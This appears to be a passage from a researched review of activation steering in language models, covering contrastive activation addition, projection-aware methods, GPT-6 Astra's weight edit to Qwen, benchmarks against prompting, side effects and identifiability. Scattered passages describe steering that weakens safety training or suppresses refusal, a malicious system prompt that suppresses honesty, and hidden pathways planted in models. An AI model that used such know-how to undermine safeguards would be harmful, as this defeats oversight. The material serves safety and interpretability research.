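CAA requires a researcher to know in advance which behaviour to contrast, and the vector may also capture unwanted differences between the two sets of texts. Sparse features help with both problems. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns its features without paired examples, and the direction a feature writes can serve as the steering vector. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features for planned words to steer Qwen 3. However, the autoencoder or transcoder has to be trained first, and feature splitting or absorption may leave no one feature that captures the behaviour.

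Shone and Dunlap have used neurons as steering vectors, which requires neither paired texts nor a trained dictionary. Adding the output direction of their "John" neuron (the vector it writes to the residual stream) should raise the score of "John" whatever the text is about, because steering bypasses the conditions that activate the neuron. A broad behaviour such as honesty probably involves many neurons, so a single neuron may be too narrow to steer it.

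Researchers can also train the vector by freezing the model's weights and using gradient descent to find the $v$ that makes the desired outputs most likely. This addresses a weakness of CAA, which finds directions that differ between two sets of texts without checking that they affect the output. Training can work with very little data. Herbster and colleagues cite a study by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors trained on a single example of misaligned behaviour generalised broadly. However, training can find many different vectors for the same behaviour. GreaterWrong's index includes a 2024 post on more than 800 "write code" vectors, all at right angles to one another.

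*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a similar method for weights. The method fine-tunes two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracts one copy's weight changes from the other's. Before general abilities suffered, adding the difference to the original weights often changed behaviour in a wider range of situations than activation steering did. A drawback is that the method requires two rounds of fine-tuning.

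### Other ways to apply a vector

Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token, however much of the concept is already there. Clamping instead sets the concept to a fixed level. If a feature has strength $f$ and writes along $d$, clamping it to $c$ gives

$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature. The "truth" to "lie" edit by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues was a clamp on three neurons.

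A refusal vector applied to every request may stop a model from answering dangerous ones, but it may also make the model refuse harmless ones. Conditional steering addresses this by first checking the activations for signs of a harmful request and adding the vector only if it finds them. Bruce W. Lee's 2024 post "Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" describes such a method.

In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues introduced two projection-aware methods, which make this decision separately for each token. They measure the token's projection $\rho$, its position along the steering direction $\hat v$ (the vector rescaled to length 1), and compare it with a threshold $m$ between the two sets of examples. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, the token stays as it is. Otherwise, one of two formulas applies:

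- **Steer-to-target** moves the token to a chosen point $t$ within the range of the good examples: $h' = h + (t - \rho)\,\hat v$.
- **Steer-to-mirror** reflects the token across the threshold, so that tokens far below it move a long way and those just below it hardly move: $h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$.

We can compare the methods with the numbers from the worked example. The two means have projections of 3 and 1, so we put the threshold at 2. The table shows where three tokens end up with ordinary addition at strength 1, clamping to 3, a target of 3 and a full reflection ($\alpha = 1$):

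| Projection before steering | Addition | Clamping | Steer-to-target | Steer-to-mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 3.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All four methods treat the first token the same way. The third token was already well within the honest range. Addition pushes it far beyond the honest examples, clamping makes it less honest, and the projection-aware methods do not change it.

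These methods need a projection that separates good tokens from bad ones. Herbster and colleagues set their threshold using averages over whole answers, so they checked that individual tokens were also well separated. In their tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, ordinary addition and both new methods largely restored honesty and compassion after a malicious system prompt had suppressed them. Ordinary addition damaged the models' other abilities the most.

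### How GPT-6 Astra steered Qwen by editing its weights

A steering vector can also be built into a model's weights, because adding the same vector to an MLP layer's output at every token is equivalent to changing that layer's bias. A widely discussed experiment in November 2026 produced a more complicated kind of built-in steering.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's performance in mathematics without using gradients. When this small model reasons before it answers, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

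*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra built a "loop direction" $u$ using the same method as CAA. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran Qwen on all eight texts, averaged the residual stream vectors separately for the productive and looping texts, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to length 1.

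Astra then edited the output directions of MLP neurons in layers 15 and 19, out of 24. If $w_j$ is the output direction of neuron $j$, the edit replaces it with

$$w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the neuron no longer writes anything along the loop direction. At higher values, it writes in the opposite direction. A neuron that used to write 0.2 along $u$ per unit of activation would write −1 at $\alpha = 6$. Astra tried several versions on batches of training problems:

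| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

The random direction had little effect, so the gains depended on the loop direction and not just on disturbing the weights. Astra chose the version that used the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most along $u$ on looping text.

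Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that this edit is a form of activation steering. At each token, the edited layer adds an extra

$$-\alpha \Big(\sum_{j \in C} a_j\,(u \cdot w_j)\Big)\, u$$

to the residual stream, where $C$ is the set of edited neurons and $a_j$ the activation of neuron $j$. The direction is always $u$. The strength is the part in front of it, which is a weighted sum of the current activations and so depends on the context. CAA would add the same amount each time, whereas this edit pushes harder when the neurons write more along the loop direction.

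Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that in layer 15 the 64 neurons wrote an average of 0.098 along $u$ on looping text and 0.063 on text where the model finished its reasoning. The edit therefore pushes more strongly during loops, but it has no threshold and also affects productive reasoning.

Takehi and colleagues presented the result as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Astra read raw weights unaided only in other experiments, such as naming the game that a small network had learned to play. It wrote Python programs to fix Qwen. Wang and colleagues point out that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to solve it. They compare Astra to a clever researcher who combines known steering techniques with synthetic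 data. Astra still came up with the texts and chose the layers and the form of the edit, but it found the loop direction by running the model, as a human researcher would.

Both follow-up studies improved parts of Astra's method by using the link to steering. Wang and colleagues got better results by training a "sensing vector", which sets how hard to push along the same direction. Barry used a standard optimisation method to choose neurons and strengths in a few minutes, a step that took Astra about eight hours, and changed only eight neurons per layer. Barry's version scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit.

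Astra's choice of texts may have been its most useful contribution. Wang and colleagues found that directions from Astra's short synthetic texts worked substantially better than those from Qwen's own answers. Barry found a smaller gap, with 47.8 per cent for a direction from Qwen's own answers.

The edit mostly let the model use an ability it already had. The unedited Qwen model scored 41.0 per cent in Syed's tests with its reasoning mode switched off, far above the 7.9 per cent baseline. Astra also did not meaningfully improve the mathematics performance of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

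Syed found that ordinary training could also stop the loops, and that part of what the training learned was a constant steering vector. The training changed only the weights with the largest gradients, most of which were attached to four channels in the first three layers. These channels have almost the same activation at every token. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, so changing what a nearly constant channel writes is an easy way to add a constant vector.

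To test this explanation, Syed trained only those four channels, calculated the constant vector for each of the three layers, and added the vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8 per cent, compared with 42.7 for the edited model and 11.5 for the original. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy, but the model finished its reasoning on only 57 problems, compared with 69 for the edited model.

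Whether constant or context-dependent steering works better depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, one of Syed's trained edits scored 39.5 per cent and Astra's scored 6.7. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1 per cent and Syed's 45.7. Adding a larger trained edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score to 62.2 per cent and halved the average number of tokens. Syed chose half strength from three values on the same test problems, but a quarter of the full strength also gave 59.8 per cent.

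## How reliably steering changes behaviour

How reliable steering is depends on four separate questions:

- **Does the average output shift?** Studies compare scores with and without the vector over many inputs.
- **Does the output shift on each input?** The average can rise even if the vector makes the behaviour less likely on some inputs.
- **Does the text stay coherent?** Strong steering can produce text that shows the behaviour but makes little sense or ignores the request.
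- **Do other behaviours stay the same?** A vector meant to reduce made-up facts might also change the model's political answers.

### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is prompting, or asking the model for the behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. For each concept, it used 72 responses written by GPT-4o mini that included the concept and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma.

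The steered models then answered ten general instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. The researchers chose the best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

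Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for text that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
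| SAE features | 0.165 |

Difference of means, the calculation behind contrastive activation addition (CAA), did better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features but far worse than prompting. The SAE features did poorly partly because their automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Directions that detect a concept well can be nearly useless for steering. Linear probes scored 0.940 at detecting concepts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), about the same as difference of means, but the probes' steering score was only 0.098.

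The task in *AxBench* is also unusual because it rewards a model for bringing a concept into its answer even where the concept doesn't belong, as Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. A method's score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it steers something like honesty.

### A different strength for each token

The strongest reply to *AxBench* is *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which tried to copy what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same response through a model with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, then subtracted the activations to find the instruction's effect at each token. The effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas CAA adds the same amount at every token.

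Their method computes the strength at each token from the current activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the method leaves some tokens unchanged. In the main version, training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations match those that the instruction produces. Herbster and colleagues also vary the strength by token, but with a fixed formula. The table shows results on the layer-20 concepts from *AxBench*:

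| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vectors with constant strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with token-specific strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The best version beat prompting on both models, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Most of the improvement over difference of means came from training the vectors and applying them at every layer. Varying the strength by token added less than 0.1.

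Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three Llama and Qwen models towards undesirable traits such as sycophancy. They compared methods at the steering strength that kept the text as coherent as prompting did. Their method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100 on the three models, against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Difference-of-means steering at one layer scored between 29 and 35.

For instructions about the format of an answer, prompting did better than steering on two of four models. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7 per cent of the instructions with prompting and at most 71.9 per cent with steering. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" cannot specify. Using both together worked best. With a prompt and a one-layer version of steering, Gemma 2 9B followed 93.1 per cent of the instructions, and its text was about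 as coherent as with the prompt alone.

Whether steering now outperforms prompting depends on which side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal, and averaged eleven side effects into one score. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having larger side effects.

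Heyman and Vandeputte's method still expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, which may be worth the side effects in some applications. The average gives all eleven side effects equal weight, so someone who cares mainly about fluency might rank the methods differently. Among the steering methods, those with trained interventions generally had a better balance than those that compute a direction directly from activations.

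Yang and colleagues then took methods trained on English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference of means made the smaller Gemma model express the concepts about as strongly as in English, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58 points on the two-point scale, and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. The method kept only 46 per cent of its overall improvement, whereas prompting kept all of its own.

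### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these scores are averages over many inputs. Braun measured the effect of CAA on individual inputs, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The measure was the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not.

Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it for about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3 per cent in one dataset to 50 per cent in another. A lower difference does not always change the answer. If it falls from 4 to 3, for example, the model still prefers the same option.

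None of the seven types of training prompt that Braun compared solved the problem. With each type, steering moved between 29 and 43 per cent of inputs away from the intended behaviour. Collecting more training pairs is also unlikely to help much, since about 150 were enough for a stable vector in most datasets.

Averaging activation differences can produce a steering vector that strengthens a behaviour on some inputs and weakens it on others. Suppose three pairs of texts have the differences $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The steering vector is their mean, $(1, 0)$. If each difference is the direction along which the model represents the behaviour for that input, the vector strengthens the behaviour on the first two inputs and weakens it on the third. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

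### What predicts success

Two properties of the training activations predict how well a vector will work. One is how closely the pairs' differences align in direction, which Braun measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the example, the cosines are 0.89, 0.89 and −1, so the average is 0.26. If the third difference were $(2, 0)$, the average would be 0.93. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger average steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

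The other property is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun used the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set's positions along that direction. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap a lot.

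In datasets where steering worked poorly, the two sets of training activations often overlapped along the steering direction. Linear classifiers could still find other directions that separated them almost completely, so the activations contained the distinction but the difference of means captured it badly. Steering along a classifier's direction may not help, because the linear probes in *AxBench* did poorly at steering.

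Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as how fast the average logit difference rises with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

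Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and each trace is the variance within one set, summed over all dimensions. The ratio is high when the sets are far apart compared with the spread inside them. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58 per cent of the variance. Agreement between pairs correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

The ratio may also help to choose a layer. In *AxBench*, the same method scored very differently at different layers. In the smaller model, which has 26 layers, difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger model, which has 42, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all single-layer methods in both models, so their results for the smaller model may understate how well difference of means can work.

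Bhattarai and Alhanai computed the ratio separately for each dataset and layer. After they removed the average differences between datasets, the ratio's correlation with steerability was still 0.74. Researchers could therefore calculate the ratio for several layers before running any steering experiments, though they would still need to test the most promising layers.

To find out why separation predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known concept direction and many interfering ones. The separation ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of active interfering directions and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. A high ratio may therefore mean that averaging has recovered roughly the right direction.

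This explanation is still tentative because the results are correlations and the tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions. Good separation might make a behaviour easier to steer but also be associated with worse text, and neither study of these predictors tested this possibility.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what else changes when steering targets one behaviour. They applied five methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used 17 datasets on subjects such as bias, hallucination, reasoning and moral judgement. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

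$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that steering did not target. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but entanglement is 10. The measure counts unintended improvements as side effects too.

Social behaviours, such as flattering users or claiming human traits, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76 per cent. Political views and moral judgements also changed a lot. Reasoning was much more stable, with average entanglement below 2 per cent. Tests of general ability can therefore miss the largest side effects.

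The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing one kind of social bias sometimes increased another. The intended effects also depended on the model. CAA made Llama 50 per cent more accurate on questions about facts not in the prompt, but steering had little effect on the same kind of hallucination in Gemma or Qwen.

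Siu and colleagues made steering more selective by rejecting, by default, vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only where it seems relevant. For hallucination, this was generally more effective than the default and only slightly increased the side effects.

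Conditional steering worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the method applied the vector too often. It also left some side effects for hallucination. In one case, it made Llama far more biased.

Steering can also weaken a model's safety training even when fluency and general knowledge stay largely intact, as Goyal and Daumé found.

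### Other models and changed prompts

A method that works on the few models in its original study may fail on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods were DoLa, which contrasts predictions from different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task from worked examples over to a new prompt. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The study did not test CAA, so it does not show how widely CAA works, but it is a good reason not to assume that a steering result holds for other model families.

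Prompts also vary in practice, and nobody is likely to adjust the strength for each one. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength per method and model and kept it fixed. They set three requirements, which they call gates:

- **Control:** The average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the effect must not vary too much between inputs.
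- **General ability:** Accuracy on unrelated tests must not fall by more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** The target answer must keep at least 80 per cent of its probability under the most damaging change to the prompt.

The summary results cover two methods, tested on four models with multiple-choice questions about refusal. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control requirement. CAA met the requirement for general ability on all four models, while the other method, based on a linear classifier, failed it on all four. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test.

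The control requirement is strict for models that already do fairly well. On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, but passing required 0.80.

The robustness results are harder to interpret. In all eight cases, the probability of the target answer fell most when the question was encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, close to chance for two options. These small models may have been unable to read the encoded question, whether or not steering still worked. Gemma 7B passed partly because its probability started at only 0.58, which made the drop smaller.

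Milder changes had mixed effects. Assigning the model a role lowered the probability for CAA from 0.78 to 0.67 on hallucination questions in Llama 2 7B Chat, but raised it from 0.75 to 0.86 on refusal questions in the 13B version.

Ding and colleagues also found that steering methods differ greatly in how much they affect general ability. Averaged over eight target behaviours, CAA changed the scores of Llama 2 7B Chat on four general tests by no more than 1 percentage point. A vector from principal component analysis, which uses the direction of greatest variation instead of the mean difference, lowered reading comprehension scores by 20 points and general knowledge scores by 14.

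### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength in short chats, but a model may later work as an agent that calls tools and reads the results over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models' tendency to refuse requests in both settings, using 200 test items and simulated tools. For each setting, Pinto tried a range of strengths and fitted a curve to find the strength that produced half the maximum effect.

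The vectors still worked in agents, and the fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height as in chat. But the strength for half of the effect often changed:

| Model | Chat | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% (not significant) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |

The units differ between models, so only the percentages are comparable. For OLMo 2 7B, the strength seemed to more than double, but the agent's text became incoherent before the strength reached that level, and Pinto excluded the result. In another test on the same model, the strength fell by 31 per cent.

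Comparing the chat and agent settings at a single strength can therefore mislead. For Llama, the effect in the agent was 7 per cent of the effect in chat at one strength and 111 per cent at another. Anyone who moves a vector from chat to an agent needs to retest a range of strengths and check that the text stays coherent at each.

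## What a successful intervention proves about the model

Suppose a researcher adds an honesty vector to a model's activations, and the model admits a mistake that it would otherwise have hidden. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents honesty along this direction and uses it to decide how to answer. But the experiment shows only that adding the vector was enough to change the answer on those prompts. The larger conclusion needs three more premises:

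- The effect is specific to this direction, so most other vectors would not have had it.
- The model could reach the steered state by itself, or at least a state that later layers process in the same way.
- The model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

A high success rate does not establish any of these.

### Is the effect specific to the direction?

The simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length. If the random vector has much less effect, as a random direction did in the tests of GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen, the result cannot be explained by the disturbance to the model's activations alone.

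Vectors of equal length do not always disturb a model equally, because later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched the disturbance instead. They adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text by the same amount, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

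$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ without steering and $q_t$ its probability with steering.

They tested a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector against sycophancy in layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, and compared it with three sets of 320 vectors:

- **Random directions.** In a space with thousands of dimensions, these are almost at right angles to the steering vector.
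- **Random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.** These are a stricter control because, like a vector for an unrelated concept, they point where real activations differ.
- **Vectors from the same pairs of texts with randomly swapped labels.** For each pair, chance decides which text counts as sycophantic.

The CAA vector had a larger average effect than every vector in the first two sets. But four of the 320 label-swapped vectors had a larger one, so the CAA vector missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

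Label swapping is a harder test than it seems because it can produce vectors close to the original. If every pair of texts differed along the same line, swapping labels at random would give a shorter vector on that line, and adjusting its strength would recover the original vector or its exact opposite. A quarter of the label-swapped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the CAA vector, and the four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Their better performance is therefore poor evidence that the CAA vector's effect had nothing to do with its direction.

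Because Luo and colleagues had 960 comparison vectors, they could also look at how the effect depends on similarity to the CAA vector:

| Average cosine with the CAA vector | Effect, as a share of the CAA vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, since vectors that point the opposite way reverse the effect. But a vector whose cosine with the CAA vector is only 0.30 still has nearly three quarters of the full effect, so the effect does not depend on one exact direction. The random directions alone averaged 26.5 per cent of the full effect. They point towards the CAA vector about as often as away from it, so their effects should roughly cancel out if only direction mattered. Some of the change in score therefore probably comes from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. The researchers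 did this analysis after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour in one layer of one model.

In the worked example of steering towards honesty, different vectors can have the same effect. The steering vector was $(2, 0)$, and a later part of the model computed the score $w \cdot h$ with $w = (1, -1)$. Adding $(2, 0)$ raises the score by 2, but so does adding $(3, 1)$ or $(0, -2)$, even though $(0, -2)$ is at right angles to the steering vector. Someone who saw only the score could not tell which of the three lies along the model's own direction for honesty.

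*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this under a linear approximation. If the matrix $J$ records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation, then the steering vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect whenever $Jv_0 = 0$. The paper also reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, vectors from two different methods had similar effects on traits such as formality, although their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This experiment is less convincing than the proof, because the effects would also look similar if neither vector did much. In the *SteerCheck* experiment, by contrast, vectors with a cosine of about −0.5 pushed the score in the opposite direction.

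Even if an effect is specific to a direction, the direction may represent a different concept from the one intended. A vector against sycophancy should make a model correct a user who is wrong, but so would a vector for contradicting people. Luo and colleagues therefore tested 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three when the user was right. The vector may simply have made the models disagree more.

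Vectors for continuing English text in French did better, passing all the comparisons in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Output language may be an easier case than sycophancy, because it is less likely to be confused with another behaviour.

### Could the model reach the steered state by itself?

In the strict sense, the answer is almost always no. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches the activation of no prompt. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple:

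1. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one could in principle list all prompts.
2. Each prompt produces one activation vector at a given layer and position. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost all of the space lies between them.
3. Steering shifts one of these points by a fixed vector. Landing exactly on another point would take a coincidence with a probability of zero.

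The proof applies to vectors computed as a difference of means, as in CAA. A researcher could design a vector that forces the activations to match at one token, but they would then almost surely differ at the next token.

The result concerns exact matches only. It holds even for a steering vector too small to affect the output, so it does not show how unusual a steered state is. The experiments are a little more informative. Mishra and colleagues took three models with about a billion parameters or fewer and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position. This search recovered the original prompts from normal activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token, and even the closest token's activations were quite far away. The researchers leave open whether a longer or very different prompt would come close.

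Text added to a prompt can reproduce the effect of a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used a vector that makes models answer in German. For each of 30 English prompts, an algorithm searched for 20 tokens to add at the end that would bring the activations just before the answer as close as possible to those the vector would produce. On Gemma 2 2B, the added text led to German answers for 86.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 90 per cent for the vector itself. On three Qwen and Llama models, the text worked for 96.7 to 100 per cent.

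An approximate match at a few tokens was enough to make the model answer in German. That is more interesting than the fact that text can do this at all, since a user can just ask. The reverse also worked fairly well. Akar averaged the changes that the added texts made to Gemma's activations over all 30 prompts and used the result as a steering vector, which produced German answers for 80 per cent of the prompts.

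The two findings are compatible because many states lead to the same output. In the worked example, steering moves the state from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$, which has a score of 1. A prompt that puts the model in the state $(2, 1)$ also gives a score of 1, and the model answers honestly in both cases. No prompt has to produce $(3, 2)$. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues found that prompts with enough example answers changed the model's behaviour in the same way as a steering vector, but the activations moved further from the steered ones.

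For most purposes, then, it matters less whether a steered state exactly matches a natural one than whether later layers process it normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions move activations outside their natural range. They call this harmless when later computation ignores the difference, and pernicious when it activates a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary text. The harm also depends on the claim, since an unusual pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to show that a vector can control a behaviour.

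Later layers may undo some of the disturbance. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took points on circles through real activations, ran them through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. Real activations lay in basins separated by barriers. Within a basin, the layers keep nearby points relatively close together. Artificial activations with similar statistics had no such barriers between them, but they gradually became more like real ones in their behaviour as they passed through the model.

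On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found separate basins for refusing and complying. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations at later tokens tended to fall in the same basin without further steering. They also used the basins to set the strength separately for each token when steering from English to Chinese. On text from a new source, this produced 77.9 per cent Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength.

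If steered activations settle in a natural basin, the rest of the computation may be close to normal. But an activation can arrive there by a route the model never takes on its own. Liu and Chen (2026) showed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four models. These pathways had no effect on any test prompt, but could become active when an intervention pushed the activations out of their usual range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them.

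One task was to change a model's choice between "he" and "she". A direction trained to do this relied mainly on the planted pathways for 81 to 100 per cent of its successes, except with a type of pathway that kept every neuron within its normal range. Checking whether the changed activation looked natural did not help identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On this task, those successes tended to be closer to real activations than the others.

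Liu and Chen also looked for such pathways in the unmodified models. They restricted later neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect remained. For mean-difference vectors, at most 0.2 per cent of successes depended heavily on neurons outside this range. This is reassuring for CAA, but the check mostly missed planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It caught at most 2.6 per cent of the successes that used them, compared with 80 to 94 per cent for planted pathways with out-of-range neurons.

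### Does the model use the direction?

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, partly because a feature that detects a concept may not cause the model to express it.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE features in Gemma 2 on both roles. For each feature, they listed the tokens that its output direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much the probability of the listed tokens rises when the feature is strengthened.

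Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Those with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

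This helps explain why SAE features did poorly in *AxBench*, which chose features by labels based on what activates them. In layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, Arad and colleagues raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 by using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. That is still about half the score for prompting, and the filter does not help with a concept that has no suitable feature.

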